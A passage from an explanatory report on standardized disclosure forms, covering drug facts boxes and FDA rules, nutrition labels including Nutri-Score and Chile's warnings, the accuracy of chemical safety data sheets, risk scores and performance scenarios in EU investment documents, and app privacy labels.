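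The FDA's position still has some merit. A partial rule would need a definition of "straightforward" evidence, which companies would probably dispute. It could also reward messy evidence, since a company with conflicting trials would not have to print its figures. A patient comparing two drugs for the same illness might find a box for only one of them. These are serious drawbacks, but in its report the FDA did not weigh them against the drawbacks of leaving benefit figures out of most advertisements.

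The FDA has also accepted uneven coverage in its own summaries. In 2015 it launched Drug Trials Snapshots, short public summaries of who took part in a drug's trials and what the trials found. Wang and colleagues note that the FDA does not produce Snapshots for every approval and that they leave out later trials. The FDA publishes the Snapshots itself, so it needed no rule binding every company, but they show that a summary can be worth publishing even if only some drugs have one.

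Drugs with several uses are the easiest problem to solve, because Schwartz and Woloshin designed the box to cover one use at a time. Their Abilify box covers only depression that persists on an antidepressant, although the drug has several other approved uses. The FDA also reviews evidence separately for each use, because a company applies for approval to treat a particular condition and submits trials in patients who have it.

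The FDA acknowledged in a footnote that a pharmacy leaflet could be tailored to the patient's illness, but argued that promotional material is specific to a product, not a use. That fairly describes a brochure covering everything a drug can treat. It fits the Abilify magazine advertisement less well, because that advertisement was entirely about depression and a single box would have matched it.

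Even if each use had its own box, some drugs would have no control group to report. Wang and colleagues report that single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the drug, were the only support for about 4% of approvals in 1995–1997 and 17% in 2015–2017. Boxes for these drugs would have no placebo column. That may be a reason to print them, because readers would see from the missing column that nobody had compared the drug with a placebo. The FDA's Snapshot for Imdelltra, a lung cancer drug, does not disclose that the drug's main trial had no control group.

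Some organizations publish boxes voluntarily, including the Harding Center in Germany and the Lisa Schwartz Foundation for Truth in Medicine, which Woloshin leads. Their work shows that independent researchers can produce boxes, but not that every drug can have one, because a voluntary publisher can skip a drug whose evidence is too hard to summarize. Voluntary boxes also have no guaranteed place in advertisements or pharmacies. The public radio station WFDD reported that Schwartz and Woloshin hoped to put their boxes into health systems and electronic medical records, so that doctors and patients could see them before choosing a drug.

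### Aducanumab, a drug with conflicting trials

The foundation's box for aducanumab is a good test of the FDA's argument, because the drug's two main trials had conflicting results. The FDA approved aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease in 2021. The company had stopped both trials early, after an interim analysis suggested that the drug would not work. In the full data from one trial, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo, a 22% smaller decline. The American Academy of Neurology told patients that the other trial failed to show such an effect.

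A box based on the first trial would have shown a small benefit, and one based on the second would have shown none, so the FDA was right that relying on a single trial can mislead. The actual box combines both trials. Wang and colleagues, who reproduce it, explain that the combined data showed no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. The box also gives figures for serious harms, including brain swelling and bleeding.

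Combining the two trials gives patients an answer they can use, but the handbook's rules do not obviously support doing so, because the results were not similar. A combined figure can also hide the disagreement. Separate columns would show the disagreement but leave patients to decide which trial to believe.

Choosing which harms to list also takes judgment. In *Presenting the Best Evidence About a Controversial New Alzheimer's Drug*, an interview from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, Woloshin said that brain swelling and bleeding were common but usually mild, and that most cases needed only a change of dose. Between 1% and 2% of patients went to hospital or had lasting complications. A single row for all brain swelling would make the drug look more dangerous than it is for most patients, and a row for hospital admissions alone would leave out most cases, so a good box probably needs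 both.

Woloshin also criticized the approval because he thought the FDA should have waited for more evidence. Aaron Kesselheim, who wrote a patient guide to the drug with him, had sat on the advisory panel that voted 10 to 0 against approval, with one abstention. Their view was well founded, but the company would probably have written a very different box from the same trials. The dispute over aducanumab is a strong argument for setting the rules on combining trials before anyone sees the results, and for having someone independent apply them.

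It is a weaker argument against having a box at all. The FDA also had to reach a single decision on these trials, and it approved the drug because it reduced the plaques that are a main feature of the disease. Some insurers looked at the evidence and refused to pay. Patients had to decide whether to take a drug with a list price of around $28,000 a year, after the company had halved it. The trials lasted only 12 to 18 months, so a careful box would also have had to list the longer-term effects as unknown. The FDA gave the company until 2030 to report a proper long-term study, but the company withdrew the drug in 2024.

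### A single page for every drug, without benefit figures

The FDA had meanwhile continued to work on pharmacy leaflets, for which its advisers had recommended the box. Brookings' *Exploring the Promise of Patient Medication Information* (2014) traces the project to a public workshop in September 2009. A public hearing and several expert meetings followed over the next year and a half.

In May 2023, the FDA proposed a rule, *Medication Guides* (2023), that would introduce a one-page document called Patient Medication Information. Companies would write the page and the FDA would approve it. Pharmacies would hand it out with every outpatient prescription, on paper unless the patient asked for an electronic copy, and the public could read all the pages in a free online database. Today patients may receive up to four kinds of leaflet, which the agency acknowledged can be incomplete, contradictory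 or hard to understand. The FDA requires the most important kind, the Medication Guide, only for certain drugs, such as those with serious risks.

The new page would have headings for what the drug is, important safety information, common side effects, and directions for use, but none for benefits. Patients would probably learn what the drug treats but not how many people it helps, and those figures are central to a drug facts box. The FDA's stated aim is to help patients use their medicines safely and effectively. Patients would receive the page when they collect the drug, usually after they and their doctor have chosen it.

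The FDA had said that it could not impose a single standardized format for benefit and risk figures on all drugs. It later proposed a standardized page for nearly all drugs that patients take at home, including those with several uses and conflicting trials. Such a page was evidently feasible when it did not have to summarize how well each drug works.

The agency expects the page to save patients time looking for information and perhaps to prevent some harm. It valued these benefits at $1.6 billion over ten years and put the costs at about $193 million. But its estimates of the benefits range from $127.5 million to $4.3 billion, and the lowest is below its main estimate of the costs. Even this case for the page is therefore uncertain, and it does not include any value from helping patients choose between drugs.

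In August 2026 the US health department moved a rule on medication guides to the final-rule stage of its regulatory agenda, as Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*. The government therefore plans to issue the rule, but it does not appear to have done so by early October. The same agenda included a proposal to require drug advertisements to disclose risks in the advertisement itself rather than elsewhere, which also concerns harms rather than benefits. The FDA proposed to phase in the new page over five years, so some drugs may not have one until the early 2030s even if the rule is finished soon.

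## Do nutrition labels change what people buy or what producers make?

Nutrition labels change what people buy only slightly, but they have led some producers to change their recipes considerably. Researchers know more about the effects of food labels than of drug facts boxes because the law requires labels on nearly all packaged food and supermarkets record what people buy. In the US, packaged foods have had the Nutrition Facts panel since 1994.

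### How the Nutrition Facts panel makes figures comparable

The FDA, which regulates most packaged food, decides what the nutrition label must include. Companies must list calories and 14 other items, including saturated fat, sodium, added sugars and fibre, in the same order and units. A company selling a very salty soup cannot leave out the sodium.

FDA rules also set out how to check a label's figures. Inspectors take 12 packages, each from a different randomly chosen shipping case, and a laboratory analyses the combined sample, normally with methods published by AOAC International, a standards body. A company can calculate its figures from ingredient data, but they must pass this test. The laboratory's result can be up to 20% above the label for calories, sugars, fats and sodium, and up to 20% below it for naturally occurring vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre.

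Two sodium figures are therefore strictly comparable within that tolerance. A shopper can rely on the difference between 170 and 400 milligrams, but probably not on the difference between 170 and 190.

Companies also have little say over the serving size. The FDA sets a reference amount for each of more than 100 types of food, using surveys of how much people eat at one time. By law, the amounts reflect what people actually eat rather than what they should eat. In 2016, the FDA raised the amount for ice cream from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup and lowered the amount for yogurt from 8 ounces to 6.

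The last element is the percent Daily Value, which is the amount in a serving as a percentage of a reference value for a whole day. The Daily Value is 2,300 milligrams for sodium, 20 grams for saturated fat and 50 grams for added sugars. The FDA advises shoppers to treat 5% or less as low and 20% or more as high. The FDA uses the same values for every product, so a company can't choose one that makes its product look healthier. The drawback is that the same value applies to both a healthy athlete and a pensioner with high blood pressure.

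### How the serving size can flatter a product

Suppose a company sells potato chips with 600 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams. The FDA's reference amount for chips is 30 grams, and companies usually print a serving of 28 grams, or one ounce. A serving has 168 milligrams of sodium, which the company rounds to 170, or 7% of the Daily Value.

The rules also depend on the size of the bag. A bag with less than twice the reference amount counts as one serving. If it has between two and three times that amount, the company must print a second column for the whole bag. A larger bag needs only the column for one serving.

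| Size of bag | What the company must print | Sodium on the panel | Sodium in the whole bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 g | The whole bag as one serving | 330 mg (14%) | 330 mg (14%) |
| 85 g | One serving and the whole bag | 170 mg (7%) and 510 mg (22%) | 510 mg (22%) |
| 100 g | One serving | 170 mg (7%) | 600 mg (26%) |

The 100-gram bag has the most salt of the three, but its panel can show the lowest percentage. Someone who eats the whole bag gets a "high" amount of sodium by the FDA's rule of thumb, but would have to multiply the listed percentage by about 3.6 to find this out.

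Rounding can make a product look even better. The reference amount for cooking spray is a quarter of a gram, which contains about 2 calories. Companies can round anything under 5 calories or half a gram of fat down to zero, so the label on a can of almost pure oil may list zero calories and zero fat.

The EU avoids most of this by using a fixed quantity. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, explain that its mandatory declaration on the back of the pack gives amounts per 100 grams or 100 millilitres. This makes it easier to compare two products, but it can make foods eaten in small amounts look worse than they are. Soy sauce, for example, looks alarmingly high in salt per 100 grams, but people eat much less than that at a time.

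### What shoppers do with the figures

Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2018) pooled 60 studies of many types of label in *A Meta-analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, the best-known estimate of effects on both consumers and producers. Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable consumption by 13.5%, though only five studies measured vegetables. World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* lists sodium, saturated fat, fruit and whole grains among the outcomes that did not change significantly.

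Shangguan and colleagues estimated the effect on producers separately. After labelling, products contained 8.9% less sodium and 64.3% less artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Both figures are uncertain. The sodium estimate rests on four studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17.3%, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers found no clear change in the calories or saturated fat in products, but few studies had measured either.

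The trans fat estimate is based on three studies. The reduction was probably real, but labels were not the only cause. When the FDA added trans fat to the panel in 2006, scientists were warning about it, some governments were restricting it, and companies could switch to other oils. The rounding rule let a company print "0 g" for a product with just under half a gram per serving.

The review by Clarke and colleagues is stronger evidence of the effect on shoppers. They did it for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review covers only calorie labels, and only studies that compared them with no label and measured people's choices objectively. In 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, labels reduced the calories people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. For a 600-calorie meal, where the standard deviation is about 185 calories, that is a reduction of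 11 calories, or 1.8%. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* equates this to about two almonds.

The reviewers rated this evidence as high certainty, meaning that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in it. They are much less sure about the effect on how much people eat. Eight randomized studies suggest a reduction of 35 calories, or 5.9%, but these were short laboratory studies, and most had weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported them. It would be surprising if labels reduced the calories people eat by three times as much as the calories they order. The laboratory setting may explain much of the gap, since people may eat less when they know they are being studied.

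Most of the evidence also comes from menus. Of the 25 studies in the review, 18 tested menus or menu boards and only three took place in supermarkets. *Enforce front of pack labelling FOPL* (2025), by the British innovation charity Nesta, used only the real-world studies of packaged food in its modelling. This is sensible but leaves very little data.

The effect may also shrink as people get used to the labels. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks* cites a study of a US fast-food chain in which customers bought 60 fewer calories per transaction just after the chain introduced labels. Over the next year, the reduction shrank to 23 calories. Even a reduction of 11 calories a meal could matter for public health if it lasted, because most adults gain weight slowly. But the randomized studies in the Cochrane review ran for 13 weeks at most, so they can't show whether the effect lasts.

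### Labels that list and labels that judge

The Nutrition Facts panel is a listing label, so readers must decide for themselves whether the amounts are good or bad. Interpretive labels include that judgement. The best-known European example is Nutri-Score, which grades foods from a dark green A to a red E. Italy opposes it and introduced its own listing label, the NutrInform Battery, in 2020. The Battery shows the energy, fats, sugars and salt in a serving and their share of a recommended daily intake, with no colours to mark a food as healthy or unhealthy (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026, *Beyond Nutri-Score*). Several studies have found that consumers understand Nutri-Score better than the Battery.

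Interpretive labels also affect choices in experiments. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* combined the results of 134 studies. Traffic-light labels, which colour each nutrient red, amber or green, multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and nutrient warnings multiplied them by 3.61. If 20 in 100 shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 27 would choose it with traffic lights and about 47 with warnings.

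These are large effects, but they may not carry over to shops. In *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque, Allais and colleagues (2021) compared four front-of-pack labels, including Nutri-Score and one that mostly listed amounts. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in 60 French supermarkets and analysed about 1.7 million purchases.

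On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score, the most effective label, increased purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but did not reduce purchases of the rest. It improved the nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought by only 2.5%.

The gap may arise because people in a laboratory compare a few products with little else to think about. Shoppers may be in a hurry, have a favourite brand or need to save money, and many never look at the label. The trials of drug facts boxes share this weakness of laboratory studies.

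Researchers who estimate a policy's benefits must choose which kind of result to use. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, a modelling study for England, assumes that traffic-light labels would cut the energy people buy from packaged food by 6.5% and warning labels by 12.9%. These figures come from the large meta-analysis. The study also assumes that the effects never fade, because its researchers found no evidence on how they change over time. Given the French trial and the fast-food study, both assumptions seem optimistic.

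### Chile's warning labels

Chile provides the best national test of a strong interpretive label. Since June 2016, companies have had to print a black octagon with the words "high in" on foods that exceed a limit for calories, sugars, saturated fat or sodium. The limits apply to foods with added sugar, salt or saturated fat. The government tightened them in 2018 and 2019, lowering the limit for sugar in solid foods from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15 and then 10. The labeling law also bans advertising foods with octagons to children and selling them in schools.

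*Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools* (Taillie, Bercholz, Popkin and colleagues, 2021) compares the purchases of 2,381 Chilean households up to the end of 2017 with the level expected from the earlier trend. Calories from products with an octagonal warning label were 23.8% below the trend, or about 49 calories per person per day. Total calories were only 3.5% below it, or about 16 a day, because extra calories from products without the label offset about two-thirds of the reduction. Sugar purchases were about 10% below the trend.

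The Chilean study had no control group, and the advertising and school rules took effect at the same time as the octagons. Its results therefore reflect all three measures together, and the octagons alone probably had a smaller effect. Some of the shift to foods without octagons may also have come from people buying the same products after their recipes changed.

Companies changed their recipes after Chile introduced nutrient limits. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages after the initial implementation of the Chilean Law* (Reyes, Smith Taillie, Popkin and colleagues, 2020) compared packaged foods before and after the first limits. The share of products above at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%, mainly because of reductions in sugar and sodium.

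Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied how both shoppers and companies responded to food labels in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*. Shoppers moved from labelled to unlabelled products, mostly when they had wrongly believed that the labelled product was healthy. People already know that chocolate bars are unhealthy, but an octagonal label on a breakfast cereal may surprise them. The economists also estimated that the companies' responses increased the benefit to consumers.

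### How cut-offs shape recipes

Those responses included bunching, where many products end up just under a cut-off. Under the strictest sugar limit, a cereal with 10.4 grams of sugar per 100 grams needs an octagon and one with 9.9 grams does not, so a company can remove the octagon by cutting half a gram. A company whose cereal has 25 grams could cut 10 grams, which would do far more for health, and still have to print the octagon. A company could also add some sugar to a cereal with 4 grams without needing an octagon.

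Bunching at a cutoff is evidence that companies pay attention to a label, but also that some do only as much as the rule rewards. A label that lists amounts has no such cutoff, because every gram changes the printed figure. It gives companies less incentive at any one point, and most shoppers won't notice a change from 25 grams to 22. US rules on rounding and bag size have still created a few cutoffs.

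Companies can also meet a limit by swapping one ingredient for another. In Chile, the share of products containing low-calorie sweeteners rose from about 38% to 44% after the law. Scientists still debate the health effects of sweeteners, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement.

### The revision of Nutri-Score

Nutri-Score's designers tried to deal with such substitution by changing the formula. It gives a product points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt, subtracts points for fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables, and turns the total into a letter. Companies using the label have had to apply a new formula since 1 January 2026, according to *Nutri-Score 2026*, a summary by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Sugar and salt now count more heavily. Drinks with sweeteners also score worse, so producers have less reason to replace sugar with sweeteners.

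CleanKids' *Neuer Nutri-Score* (2026) reports a check by the consumer group foodwatch, which found that Kellogg's cornflakes fell from B to D and Coca-Cola Light from B to C, while an olive oil rose from C to B. Nesquik cocoa powder fell from B to D. Its grade applies to the drink made with low-fat milk, not to the powder, which is another case where the chosen quantity makes a product look better.

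None of these grades changed because of a new recipe. Old and new grades are not comparable, and a shopper who remembers cornflakes as a B could easily think the company had made them worse. Sodium figures on a label that lists nutrient amounts don't have this problem, though the percentage beside them can change when a regulator revises the daily value.

Nutri-Score is voluntary, so companies can also leave. CleanKids' *Strengerer Nutri-Score* (2026) reports that foodwatch found 33 manufacturers based in Germany, including Danone and PepsiCo, that had withdrawn some or all of their brands since 2023, after the stricter formula was announced. Foodwatch calls this cherry-picking, and the timing supports that charge. But about 960 companies were taking part in April 2025, so most have stayed. PepsiCo also kept the label on Lay's chips, although foodwatch found that the salted variety had dropped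 from C to D. Fear of a worse grade is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

Withdrawals make the label less useful for every other product. If only foods with good grades show them, a shopper cannot tell whether an unlabelled food would get a bad grade or is just outside the scheme. In France, where the label covers about 60% of the food market, Destination Santé's *Nutri-Score : faut-il le rendre obligatoire ?* cites a survey of 219 savoury snacks in which 32% had no grade, down from 64% in 2021.

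Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Nutri-Score in the dock*, reports that the dairy company Lactalis is challenging in court France's adoption of the new Nutri-Score formula, which treats some dairy products as beverages. Under this formula, water is the only drink that can get an A, while low-fat milk usually gets a B and whole milk a C. Lactalis argues that the formula penalizes dairy unfairly and breaches EU rules on food information. A decision will probably take 18 months to two years.

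Interpretive labels are easier to use largely because someone else has already made judgements about health and diet, such as whether to compare milk with cheese or with cola, and how many grams of protein make up for a gram of sugar. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a carton of milk, but it can't settle those questions. Each judgement helps some companies and hurts others, so disputes are hard to avoid.

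### Where the rules stand in 2026

The FDA proposed a front-of-pack label in January 2025. The small black-and-white box lists the percent Daily Value of saturated fat, sodium and added sugars per serving and marks each "Low", "Med" or "High". The cut-offs follow the agency's rule of thumb that 5% or less is low and 20% or more is high. The label mixes the two types because it rates each nutrient but doesn't grade the whole food.

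The box would have the same serving-size problem. The 100-gram bag of chips would show "Med" for sodium, although the whole bag would be "High". The box would also create two cut-offs for each nutrient, so products seem likely to bunch just under 20%.

The US health department planned to issue the final rule in May 2026 (*Regulatory Agenda*, 2025). The new target is December 2026, though such dates are goals, not commitments (Mondaq, *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions*). The rule's content may also change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wants to redesign front-of-pack labels to help people avoid ultra-processed food, possibly with traffic lights (Crawford, 2026, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition*).

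The government has since proposed a definition of ultra-processed food. According to National Law Review's *HHS and USDA Unveil Proposals on Ultra-Processed Foods and School Meal Standards*, it depends mainly on a food's listed ingredients, including certain colours, sweeteners and preservatives. The agencies say the definition is for research only and that meeting it does not mean a food is harmful. If warnings were based on it, companies would have a reason to replace those additives, but much less reason to cut salt or sugar.

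In Europe, a single mandatory label looks unlikely. Bambridge-Sutton notes that the European Commission declined in 2025 to commit to Nutri-Score. National schemes remain in place, such as traffic light labels in the UK and Ireland and the Nordic Keyhole for healthier products. Seven countries use Nutri-Score, according to foodwatch Österreich's *Regierungsversprechen auf Eis* (2026). The group complains that Austria's government has not yet created a legal basis even for voluntary use. In March 2026, a French member of parliament introduced a bill to make Nutri-Score mandatory. EU law lets a country recommend a front-of-pack label but not impose one on its own, so the bill would probably face a legal challenge if it passed.

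### How much depends on readers and how much on producers

A new recipe affects everyone who buys the product, including people who never read labels. Suppose one bread buyer in 20 responds to a label by switching to a loaf with 30% less salt. Average salt intake from bread then falls by 1.5%. If bakeries instead cut the salt in every loaf by 10%, average intake falls by 10%, provided people don't add salt back at the table or switch to a saltier brand.

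The evidence mostly suggests that nutrition labels change what producers make more than what people buy. Labels lead people to choose meals with about 2% fewer calories, and they improved purchases in French supermarkets by a similarly small amount. Producers have made larger changes to trans fat, probably to sodium, and in Chile to sugar. Neither shoppers nor producers have cut calories much, perhaps because removing calories from a food is harder than swapping its oil.

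Nobody can yet divide the total benefit exactly between changes in recipes and changes in purchases, because studies of the two measure different nutrients in different countries, and a change in one affects the other. The evidence on producers is also patchy. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found 39 suitable articles, of which 21 were about Australia and New Zealand and only seven about South America.

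Producers seem to have plenty of room to improve their products. *Monitoring the nutrition quality of Europe's food offer* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) compares cereals, bread, dairy products, cold meats and soft drinks in 21 European countries. Sugar, fat, salt and fibre vary widely within many sub-categories, so a company with a salty or sugary product could often cut the salt or sugar a good deal and still be within the range people already buy.

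Readers still matter, because companies have little reason to change a recipe for a label that nobody reads. A few attentive shoppers may be enough, along with journalists, retailers and consumer groups who compare products for everyone else. The law can also give companies a reason, as in Chile, where an octagonal warning label keeps a product out of schools whether or not any parent reads it. Most of the benefit of nutrition labels probably comes from producers changing their recipes, at least for ingredients they can replace cheaply, but this depends on companies believing that someone will act on the label.

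## Do fact sheets stay accurate when companies fill them in themselves?

Fact sheets that companies fill in themselves are often inaccurate. Like food companies, suppliers of chemicals, investment products and phone apps fill in fixed forms, but much of what they report is harder to measure than salt or sugar, and few people check it. European inspectors recently found faults in about a third of the chemical safety data sheets they examined. Many of the apps that claim to collect no data contact tracking companies. Sellers of investment products could follow the official formula exactly and still publish misleading figures.

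### What goes into a safety data sheet

A safety data sheet describes the hazards of a chemical product and how to use it safely. The supplier writes it and sends it to business customers. It has 16 sections in a fixed order, beginning with the product's identity, hazards and ingredients. The middle sections cover first aid, firefighting, spills, storage, protective equipment, physical properties, reactivity and toxicity. The last sections cover environmental effects, disposal, transport, regulation and other information.

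In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires sections 1 to 11 and section 16. Under OSHA's *Appendix D to §1910.1200*, a supplier with nothing to report under a heading must state that no information is available. The US adopted the 16-section format late, in 2012. When OSHA first required the sheets in 1983, it let companies use any layout, because manufacturers that already wrote sheets did not want to change them.

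OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), a review of the first 20 years of its hazard communication rules, describes two weaknesses that a standard layout cannot fix. US rules set no qualifications for the people who write chemical safety sheets, so although large manufacturers employ specialists, a small firm may write its own without one. Suppliers also only have to pass on existing information, and little exists for many chemicals, especially mixtures.

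The second weakness contributed to a researcher's death. She was wearing latex gloves, as the sheet recommended, when one or more drops of dimethylmercury fell on her hand in a university laboratory. She died ten months later. An independent laboratory tested the gloves and found that the chemical passes through latex almost instantly, but no rule had required anyone to run that test before recommending them.

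### What audits of the sheets found

In 1991, OSHA commissioned a study in which a physician and a toxicologist compared 150 sheets with standard reference works. First-aid advice was complete and correct on 76% of the sheets, but only 37% described the health effects accurately. Protective equipment and exposure limits were each correct on 47%. Eleven percent of the sheets were accurate in all four areas.

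*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) reviewed 24 studies. Most of the studies of accuracy found that the sheets did not cover every chemical in the product, and some of the missing chemicals were known carcinogens or serious sensitizers (substances that can cause allergies). An inspector who only reads the sheet would miss these omissions. *The Verification of Hazardous Ingredients Disclosures in Selected Material Safety Data Sheets* describes laboratory analyses of the products, and each one found undisclosed hazardous ingredients at levels the supplier had to declare. The researchers selected the sheets, so the results don't show how common such omissions are.

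Sheets can be wrong even when a chemical's hazards are well established. The BlueGreen Alliance, a US coalition of unions and environmental groups, and the software company Clearya checked 655 sheets for 34 chemicals whose hazards at least three official bodies agree on. According to the alliance's *The Study*, 30% of the sheets had inaccurate hazard warnings. One sheet for vinyl chloride, which is known to cause cancer, listed only irritation of the skin, eyes and airways. Fifteen of 20 sheets for 1,3-butadiene omitted harm to reproduction.

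These errors are easy to verify, though an advocacy group may be inclined to find them. Large firms were also at fault. In a sample from 3M, BASF and Covestro, 7 of 30 sheets for chemicals that harm reproduction did not accurately warn of that harm.

Suppliers in Europe omitted reproductive harm on 10% of the relevant sheets, compared with 22% in the US and 27% in Asia-Pacific. This may be because EU law fixes the hazard classification of many substances, while US suppliers classify their products themselves. But the gap for cancer was small, at 12% in Europe and 15% in the US.

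The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinates the largest regular audits. In 2023, inspectors from 28 countries checked more than 2,500 sheets and found that 35% broke the rules, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a copy of the agency's press release. In a podcast on the project, ECHA officials said that only 13% of the sheets lacked a required element or subsection, but 27% had information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible. A fixed form makes missing information easier to spot, but not wrong information. In the section on hazards, the most frequent fault was a wrong or incomplete classification.

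The officials compared the 35% with 52% in a project 11 years earlier and 48% in one about 20 years ago. One of them advised taking the improvement "with a pinch of salt", because each project checked different things. The table adds details from *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, a poster by the US-based Society for Chemical Hazard Communication.

| Results published | What inspectors mainly checked | Sheets checked | Share that broke the rules |
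|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Language and the 16-section format | 7,049 | 17% |
| 2013 | The same, according to SCHC | 4,500 | 52% |
| 2019 | The data in six sections | 3,134 | 33% |
| 2024 | New requirements, completeness and quality | Over 2,500 | 35% |

The jump from 17% to 52% may be due more to how errors were counted than to a change in suppliers' accuracy. The 52% in ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* is a share of companies, not sheets, so a company with one faulty sheet among ten would count the same as one whose sheets were all faulty. The samples may not be typical either. ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019) includes a warning that its results do not necessarily represent the market. These audits show that errors are common, but not whether the sheets are improving.

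When inspectors find a fault, they usually send written advice, and they fine or prosecute in a minority of cases. This is reasonable for a first mistake by a small firm, but it means a supplier who gets the sheet wrong risks little beyond having to correct it.

### What workers understood

OSHA also commissioned a comprehension test in which 91 workers each answered questions about four sheets, with the sheets available to consult. On average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best on simple instructions, such as how to give first aid, and worst on which organs a chemical damages and whether the harm is immediate or long-term. Nicol and colleagues found that poor layout and complex language were associated with low comprehension across studies, and that many workplaces made little use of the sheets.

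Part of the problem is that one document has to serve several audiences. A doctor needs to know a chemical's lethal dose, while a worker mostly needs to know which gloves to wear. OSHA rejected a second sheet for workers because the container label and training already inform them.

One alternative is the International Chemical Safety Cards, produced by the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, which describe a chemical in short standard phrases that international experts have reviewed. In the OSHA study, 18 of the workers also read a card, and their average score was 6% to 23% higher than on the sheets. That sample is tiny, but the cards are better worded and their authors are more independent. However, the BlueGreen Alliance puts the number of cards at only 1,700, for 45,000 chemicals in commerce, and OSHA estimated in 2004 that US workplaces used 650,000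 hazardous products. Regulators rely on suppliers largely because nobody else could write that many sheets.

### How EU investment documents rate risk

Since 2018, EU law has required companies that offer packaged investments, such as investment-linked insurance, to ordinary savers to publish a key information document of no more than three pages. The company fills it in, and national financial supervisors mostly check it after publication. The document leaves the company much less to judge than a safety data sheet does, because the regulation prescribes the formulas as well as the headings.

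One result is a risk indicator from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). For an ordinary fund, the company takes about five years of past returns and estimates a bad outcome over the recommended holding period, one that only 2.5% of outcomes should fall below. Statisticians call this the value at risk, or VaR. The company then converts it into the yearly volatility (the typical size of price swings) that would produce such an outcome. If VaR is a logarithmic return and T is the holding period in years, the formula is:

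equivalent volatility = (√(3.842 − 2 × VaR) − 1.96) / √T

If returns follow a bell curve with volatility σ, VaR equals −1.96σ√T − σ²T/2, and the formula gives back σ. For less regular returns, it gives a fund with rare large losses a higher figure than its everyday swings would suggest. The result decides the market-risk class:

| Equivalent volatility | Market-risk class |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 1 |
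| 0.5% to 5% | 2 |
| 5% to 12% | 3 |
| 12% to 20% | 4 |
| 20% to 30% | 5 |
| 30% to 80% | 6 |
| Above 80% | 7 |

The company also rates the chance that the issuer fails to pay, and this rating can raise the final number but not lower it.

Two competent analysts with the same price history should reach the same number, so the indicators of two funds are comparable in a way that two toxicity warnings often are not. But the number describes the past, and a fund whose assets seldom trade can look stable because there are few recent sales to show what they are worth. The scale also has cut-offs, as food warning labels do, so funds with volatilities of 11.9% and 12.1% fall into different classes.

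### How a correct calculation misled investors

The performance scenarios caused much more trouble. Each document had to show what an investor might get back in unfavourable, moderate, favourable and stress scenarios. For most funds, the formula took the average return of the previous five years and projected it forward. The unfavourable scenario was the 10th percentile of that projection, so only one outcome in ten should be worse.

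Suppose a fund had grown by 12% a year for five years, with volatility of 10%. Before costs and some small corrections in the official formula, the moderate result for a saver who invested €10,000 for another five years would be about €17,600. The unfavourable result is 1.28 standard deviations lower, or about €13,200. The document would therefore show a gain of nearly a third as the unfavourable result, and give the fund a fairly low 3 on the risk scale.

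When the first documents appeared in 2018, share prices had been rising for years, so examples like this were plausible. The scenarios were most optimistic after a boom, when buyers arguably most needed a warning, and would have been most pessimistic after a crash. Even a saver who understood the table perfectly would have been misled by its figures.

The UK's Association of Investment Companies, a trade body whose members had to publish the documents, campaigned against them as misleading. Its members had their own reasons to dislike the paperwork, but in January 2018 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority also acknowledged that the scenarios for a minority of products could look too optimistic. Firms still had to publish the figures, but the regulator said they could add explanations.

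Amended EU rules changed the formula from January 2023. For most funds, the unfavourable, moderate and favourable figures now come from the worst, middle and best results over past periods as long as the recommended holding period. The company looks back at least ten years and fills gaps in the fund's own history with a suitable benchmark. The unfavourable figure is now based on a past result of the fund or its benchmark rather than a projection of the latest trend. But ten years contain only two separate five-year periods, so a decade without a crash could still make a fund look safe.

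After leaving the EU, the UK removed the numerical scenarios from its version in 2022 and asked companies to describe in words what might affect returns. Descriptions are less likely to imply a false forecast, but they are harder to compare than figures. Neither approach gives investors a reliable estimate of future returns, because no such estimate exists.

### Privacy labels that omit tracking

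The newest of these forms are privacy labels for phone apps. Apple introduced them in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed with its Data Safety section in May 2022, according to *Matcha* (2024). A label lists the types of data an app collects, what the data are used for, and whether the developer links them to an individual. On Apple's form, "collect" means sending the data off the device. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) notes that developers fill in Apple's labels by hand and that the labels are not connected to the app's code.

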